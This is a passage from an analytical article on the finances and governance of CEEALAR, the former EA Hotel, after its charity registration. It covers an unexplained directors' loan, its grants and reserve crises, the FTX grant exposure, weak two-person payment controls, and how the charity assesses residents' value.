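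Giving away the buildings may have reduced Colbourn's power over the charity more than giving up the director's job did. A landlord can end a lease or sell to someone else without the trustees' agreement. A CIO can use its property only for its charitable purposes, and if CEEALAR closed, anything left after its debts would have to go to similar purposes, not back to the founder.

### The "Directors' Loan Account"

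Both balance sheets also list a debt of £89,649.43 under "Directors' Loan Account", due within one year. The annual reports published with them state, "We have no debts."

| | 31 October 2022 | 31 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £80,477 | £68,821 |
| Cryptocurrency | £8,413 | £8,413 |
| Directors' Loan Account | −£89,649 | −£89,649 |
| Buildings | £135,000 | £135,000 |
| Net assets | £134,240 | £122,585 |

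The accounts do not name the lender, and the heading does little to identify them, because a CIO has trustees rather than company directors. The same balance sheets list £1 of "Ordinary Shares", which a CIO cannot issue, so whoever prepared them probably used a company template. "Director" might refer to a trustee, the executive director or nobody in particular.

The balance was the same to the penny in both years, and neither year's accounts show any interest, so the lender was evidently not pressing for repayment. Perhaps the trustees wrote "no debts" because they had borrowed nothing from a bank, or because they did not expect to repay this money. But if a lender gives up a claim, that is a donation, and the debt should come off the balance sheet. While it remains there, the report contradicts the accounts.

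The loan was large for a charity of this size. In October 2023 the charity's cash and cryptocurrency together were £12,415 less than it owed on the account, so it could not have repaid the loan on demand without raising money or selling property. The report for that year put reserves at four months of operating costs. That calculation evidently left out the loan, since cash alone would have covered about four months at that year's rate of spending.

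A loan from a trustee would not have been improper in itself. The template allows trustees to lend to their charity and charge interest up to the Bank of England's base rate, and the Commission's notes advise the charity to document the amount and the terms. CEEALAR may have done this privately. A sentence in the annual report saying who had lent the money and whether they wanted it back would have cleared this up for donors.

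The independent examiner, who checks the accounts less thoroughly than an auditor would, raised no concerns in either year. The trustees approved the second set of accounts in August 2024, nine months after Smith joined the board. The next annual report, which Colbourn signed for the trustees in August 2025, again said the charity had no debts.

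## Fundraising and financial oversight since registration

Registration allowed CEEALAR to claim Gift Aid, which turns a £100 gift from a UK taxpayer into £125, and to apply to foundations that fund only charities. The Charity Commission's register shows that HMRC, the UK tax authority, recognises CEEALAR for Gift Aid.

Gift Aid cannot have added much, because most of CEEALAR's money comes from institutions rather than individuals. The accounts filed with the Charity Commission for the year to October 2022 show £55,341 in donations and £99,306 in grants, so grants were 64% of income. The accounts list no other income, so any reclaimed tax is presumably included in donations. It could have made up at most a fifth of them, about £11,000, or 7% of the year's income. By November 2025 CEEALAR was getting only 16% of its budget from non-institutional sources, so Gift Aid would have supplied at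 most about 3% of the budget.

By late 2023, CEEALAR was offering a fiscal sponsorship arrangement for donors who could not benefit from Gift Aid. Registration probably helped with this too, since the hotel's lack of non-profit status had been an obstacle in 2019.

### The grants

Access to foundations was a more valuable benefit of registration. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and other donors. According to its *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022), SFF made grants to existing charities and sent projects without an "institutional home" to a sister programme for smaller grants. Under these rules, the EA Hotel as it was in 2019 would have had to use the sister programme or find a sponsor.

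CEEALAR had received over $80,000 from SFF by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's page on the charity. SFF made it a second grant in the year to October 2023 and gave more the year after. The FTX Future Fund, financed mainly by the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, made a grant in 2022. In 2024 CEEALAR also received money from AI Safety Tactical Opportunities, which supports AI safety work, and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that help the effective altruism movement.

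CEEALAR names these funders in its annual reports but does not give the amounts. It described the Infrastructure Fund's grant as a full year of funding, which would be roughly £150,000 at the monthly cost of £12,500 it reported in late 2023.

### Income and spending

The totals below come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* and the charity's own accounts.

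| Period ending 31 October | Income | Spending | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £214,224 | £211,632 | +£2,592 |
| 2022 | £154,646 | £132,763 | +£21,883 |
| 2023 | £184,507 | £196,162 | −£11,655 |
| 2024 | £284,498 | £165,577 | +£118,921 |

The apparent drop in income in 2022 probably reflects a longer first accounting period. The Commission registered the charity in June 2020 and lists no accounts for any period ending before October 2021, so the first row almost certainly covers 17 months. Scaled to 12 months, it comes to about £151,000 of income and £149,000 of spending. On that basis, income hardly changed in 2022, then rose by 19% in 2023 and 54% in 2024.

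Spending fell in 2022. CEEALAR closed to new grantees from mid-May to the end of July for building maintenance, and hosted only a few until October. The next year it finished renovating the second building, and its bill for light, power and heating rose from £14,139 to £21,828.

The split between grants and donations is impossible to follow after 2022, because the 2023 accounts put all income, including the second SFF grant, under "Donations Received". Donors could therefore learn less from the later accounts than from the earlier ones about how far CEEALAR depended on foundations.

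### From one shortage to the next

The trustees aimed to hold at least six months' operating costs in reserve, and preferably 12. They had six months' worth in October 2022 and again in August 2023, when they hoped for significant grants within a couple of months. SFF, the charity's largest donor, then turned down its request for funding.

Three and a half years after registration, CEEALAR (2023) announced that its existence was at risk, with less than four months' money left. It wanted to raise £25,000, which Colbourn would match, to keep going until the end of May and apply for another round of grants. A reader asked what would happen to the matching money if donors gave less. Colbourn, still the funder of last resort, answered that he would probably (90%) pay enough to reach May anyway. He put the chance at 65% if too few other people seemed to think the charity worth funding, because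 he did not want to be the only one who did.

The £12,500 monthly cost in that winter's appeal was well below the average of about £16,300 in the accounts for the year just ended. A reader had noticed a similar but smaller gap in 2019. This time the lower figure was a reasonable forecast, since spending averaged about £13,800 a month over the following year. But donors could not have compared the two figures at the time, because the Commission did not receive the accounts until September 2024.

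Gifts from former residents and other supporters paid for several more months. CEEALAR had just over a month's money left when AI Safety Tactical Opportunities gave it an emergency grant meant to last until the end of 2024. The Infrastructure Fund then paid for another year. That summer, CEEALAR (2024) reported about a year and a half of runway, up from four months the previous November. The trustees planned a low-risk investment strategy for the extra money but never adopted one, because reserves covered more than 12 months of costs for only a few months.

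CEEALAR reported 12 months of reserves for October 2024. This fits the accounts, in which the year's surplus and the cash left from the year before total about £188,000, or 13 to 14 months of spending at that year's rate. In August 2025, after another significant grant, the trustees wrote that costs were covered until mid-2026.

Three months later, CEEALAR launched a new appeal with about four months' money left, until roughly March (CEEALAR, 2025). The trustees' August forecast implied that about seven months' money would remain. The larger budget planned for 2026 could explain the difference. Ten months' costs at the 2024 rate come to about £138,000, and three months' spending would reduce that to £97,000. This would last a little over four months at the appeal's budget of £270,000 a year.

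The appeal's own figures are harder to reconcile. It gave the full 2026 budget as £270,000 but the funding gap as £330,000. It also described the gap as about 90% of the projected budget, which implies a budget of about £367,000. Either budget would far exceed the charity's 2024 spending. The most urgent item was £30,000 for the original roof of the charity's nineteenth-century building, which was at risk of collapse. Paying for it from reserves would have left the charity closer to closing.

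Small donors were unlikely to fill a gap of that size. *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (Colbourn, 2025) made the same appeal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. The page showed $3,226 raised towards a goal of $150,000, including some money from a 2024 fundraising round.

CEEALAR was still on the Charity Commission's register in June 2026, after the four months had run out, so it had at least not dissolved. The accounts due by 31 August 2026 cover only the year to October 2025, which ended just before the appeal. The accounts covering the appeal's outcome are not due until August 2027.

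### Did charitable status bring in the money?

The timing suggests that registration alone was not enough to secure funding. Income hardly changed between the first two periods, and the largest rise came in the fourth year after registration. CEEALAR was already a charity when SFF first funded it, refused it in 2023 and then funded it again. It was also a charity when it wrote on the forum that it had "so far been unsuccessful" with the Infrastructure Fund, which later paid for a whole year.

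Charitable status could only get an application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) considered. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) describes a round in which six recommenders estimated how much good each additional dollar would do for each application. They revised their estimates after discussion, and the process used them to simulate different ways of dividing the money. An eligible charity could still get nothing if the money seemed likely to do more good elsewhere.

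Meanwhile, much more money became available. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported that the Future Fund might give away as much as $1 billion in its first year. SFF expected to distribute about $8 million in the second half of 2022, and Granted AI, a listing of grant opportunities, gives a range of $14–28 million for SFF's main round of 2026. AI safety had been a large part of the hotel's work since it opened, and in autumn 2024 CEEALAR directed its outreach and programming towards the field. An unregistered EA Hotel would probably have gained something from the growth in funding too, since in 2019, before the charity existed, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund had leaned towards paying the hotel's costs for a year.

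Registration probably made it possible, or at least much easier, for CEEALAR to get grants from SFF, its largest donor by 2023. The growth of the field and CEEALAR's work on AI safety better explain the jump in 2024. Even the advantage with SFF has since shrunk. According to Granted AI, incorporated for-profit companies could also apply in 2026.

Registration may also have persuaded the individual donors who had been waiting for it in 2019 to give. Donations in the year to October 2022 were about £55,000, compared with the £36,000 that people other than Colbourn had given by autumn 2019. But the accounts do not list Colbourn's own gifts separately, so the increase may not have come from new donors.

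### Accounts and independent examination

In return for these advantages, the charity had to make its annual accounts and trustees' report public on the register. For the years to October 2024, a charity in England and Wales needed an independent examination if its income was above £25,000, and generally an audit if it was above £1 million. CEEALAR's income was always between these thresholds. The examiner also had to belong to a recognised professional body if income was above £250,000, a level CEEALAR passed only in 2024.

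An auditor gives an opinion on whether accounts are true and fair, while an examiner mainly checks them against the charity's records and reports anything that seems wrong. The same examiner, a member of the Chartered Institute of Management Accountants, reviewed CEEALAR's accounts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and had no material concerns. In each report he asks the trustees to consider the recommendations in "Section B", but that section is blank in all three.

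In the 2021/22 annual report, filed with the Charity Commission, the trustees confirmed that they had "actioned in full" several improvements the examiner had suggested the previous year. They did not list the improvements again, but next described a new financial controls policy, so at least one probably concerned payments.

CEEALAR spent £8,663 on accountancy in the year to October 2022, or 6.5% of its total spending, and £2,850 the year after. The 2022 bill was more than three-quarters of the most that Gift Aid could have brought in that year, though the hotel would have needed some bookkeeping anyway.

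Accounts are due ten months after the end of the financial year. CEEALAR filed its accounts for 2021 and 2022 on the last permitted day, those for 2023 three days late and those for 2024 nineteen days late. In 2025 the trustees approved their report two days before the deadline, but the examiner did not sign his report until 17 September. Delays this short hardly matter to a donor. The ten months allowed by law matter more to anyone following CEEALAR, because its finances can go from comfortable to critical in three months. The trustees partly make up for the wait by including the charity's current reserves in each report.

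### The FTX grant

FTX, the exchange behind the Future Fund, collapsed in November 2022, and customers' money turned out to be missing. Charities that had taken Future Fund grants risked claims from the people trying to repay those customers. CEEALAR's trustees condemned the actions of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his inner circle. They also sent the Charity Commission a serious incident report, which charities use to tell the regulator about events that threaten significant harm or loss.

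CEEALAR did not state the size of its FTX grant, but it was probably no more than £99,306, the total the charity received in grants from all sources in the year to October 2022. The grant almost certainly belongs to that year, because the fund launched in 2022 and FTX collapsed within days of the start of the charity's next financial year. If the whole £99,306 came from FTX, the charity's £80,477 in cash would not have covered repayment.

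Trustees use a serious incident report to show the regulator that they know of a problem, and the regulator can then ask what they are doing about it. The report does not protect the charity from a claim. The CIO form gave Colbourn himself more practical protection, but the charity's assets, including its building, would have been at risk.

The trustees planned to monitor the matter for six years and then, if nothing further had happened, assume that the grant was safe. They did not explain why they chose six years, but it is the usual time limit for many civil claims in England. Counted from their report, signed in August 2023, the period would end in August 2029. They did not mention FTX in either of the next two annual reports, and the balance sheets for 2022 and 2023 have no line for a possible repayment. These omissions are defensible if the trustees thought a claim unlikely, but they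 could easily have confirmed each year that nothing had happened.

### Two people for one payment

The financial controls policy requires two people to authorise any payment above certain amounts, which makes fraud and mistakes less likely. In August 2023 the trustees disclosed that the bank's system for this did not work properly, so one person could still approve a payment alone. The trustees were applying for an account elsewhere.

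A year later CEEALAR had the new account and was adding the trustees to it. By August 2025 the trustees had found that the new bank's controls were also incomplete and that one person could still bypass them. They had not found a bank with the controls they wanted.

This is slightly inconsistent with the trustees' earlier assurance that they had carried out the examiner's recommendations in full. They may well have adopted every policy he asked for, but for at least two years the bank could not fully enforce this one. The charity also kept money with online payment services, and the trustees did not explain whether the rule applied there. They also did not describe a substitute, such as having a second person check the statements every month, which would at least reveal an improper payment afterwards.

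Nothing in the accounts or the examiner's reports suggests that anyone misused the charity's money. The trustees deserve some credit for publishing an unflattering detail that no outsider could have found in the accounts.

### Value for money

CEEALAR has its own test of whether residents are worth supporting, which neither the accounts nor the examination covers. For stays of more than 30 days, a committee of trustees, advisers and the community manager compares the expected value of an applicant's work with that of giving the cost of the stay to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty. The work has to be worth at least as much, and the required value rises as rooms fill up. The trustees and advisers assessing the application decide by majority, though any trustee can veto it.

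CEEALAR puts the cost of hosting someone at under £1,100 a month, or under £6,600 for six months. An examiner can check that the charity spent the money, but it takes judgement to decide whether six months of someone's research will do as much good as giving the same amount in cash to poor families. That judgement is very uncertain if the person is new to the field.

CEEALAR could have tested its judgement by tracking what residents did afterwards, but for years it had little data. In 2023 Renan Araujo, a reader of its Manifund page, asked for its success rate. The operations manager replied on Colbourn's behalf that the charity lacked concrete data because it had only recently got back in touch with former residents after the pandemic and staff turnover. He estimated that, of about 200 past guests it knew something about, at least half still worked on causes the movement cared about, and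 that at least a third of those (33 or more people) could not have done so without the hotel. He put the number of guests in high-impact jobs at roughly ten. These were one employee's estimates, and the guests who had stayed in touch may have been the more successful ones.

The 2025 appeal gave more figures, including a 106% increase in productivity over what residents would otherwise have achieved, but did not explain how CEEALAR had measured this. A more convincing example is ML4Good UK, which runs short, intensive AI safety courses. Its organisers met at the hotel, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation, with a grant to run 18 courses. CEEALAR planned to contact former residents 6, 12 and 24 months after they left, and to calculate costs per outcome that funders could compare with those of other projects.

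CEEALAR also planned a three-month AI safety fellowship. In the comments, it argued that funders find subsidised housing for self-directed people vague and hard to evaluate, whereas a fellowship with tracked outcomes gives them something concrete. One reader thought the movement already had plenty of fellowships but lacked places where people could work "without constantly performing for funders". Sasha Cooper, one of the charity's first trustees, accepted that it might have to follow the funding to stay open, but warned against tying it for long to the belief that AI would bring disaster within a few years. CEEALAR replied that it would keep its open-ended stays and was trying not to lock itself into any single cause.
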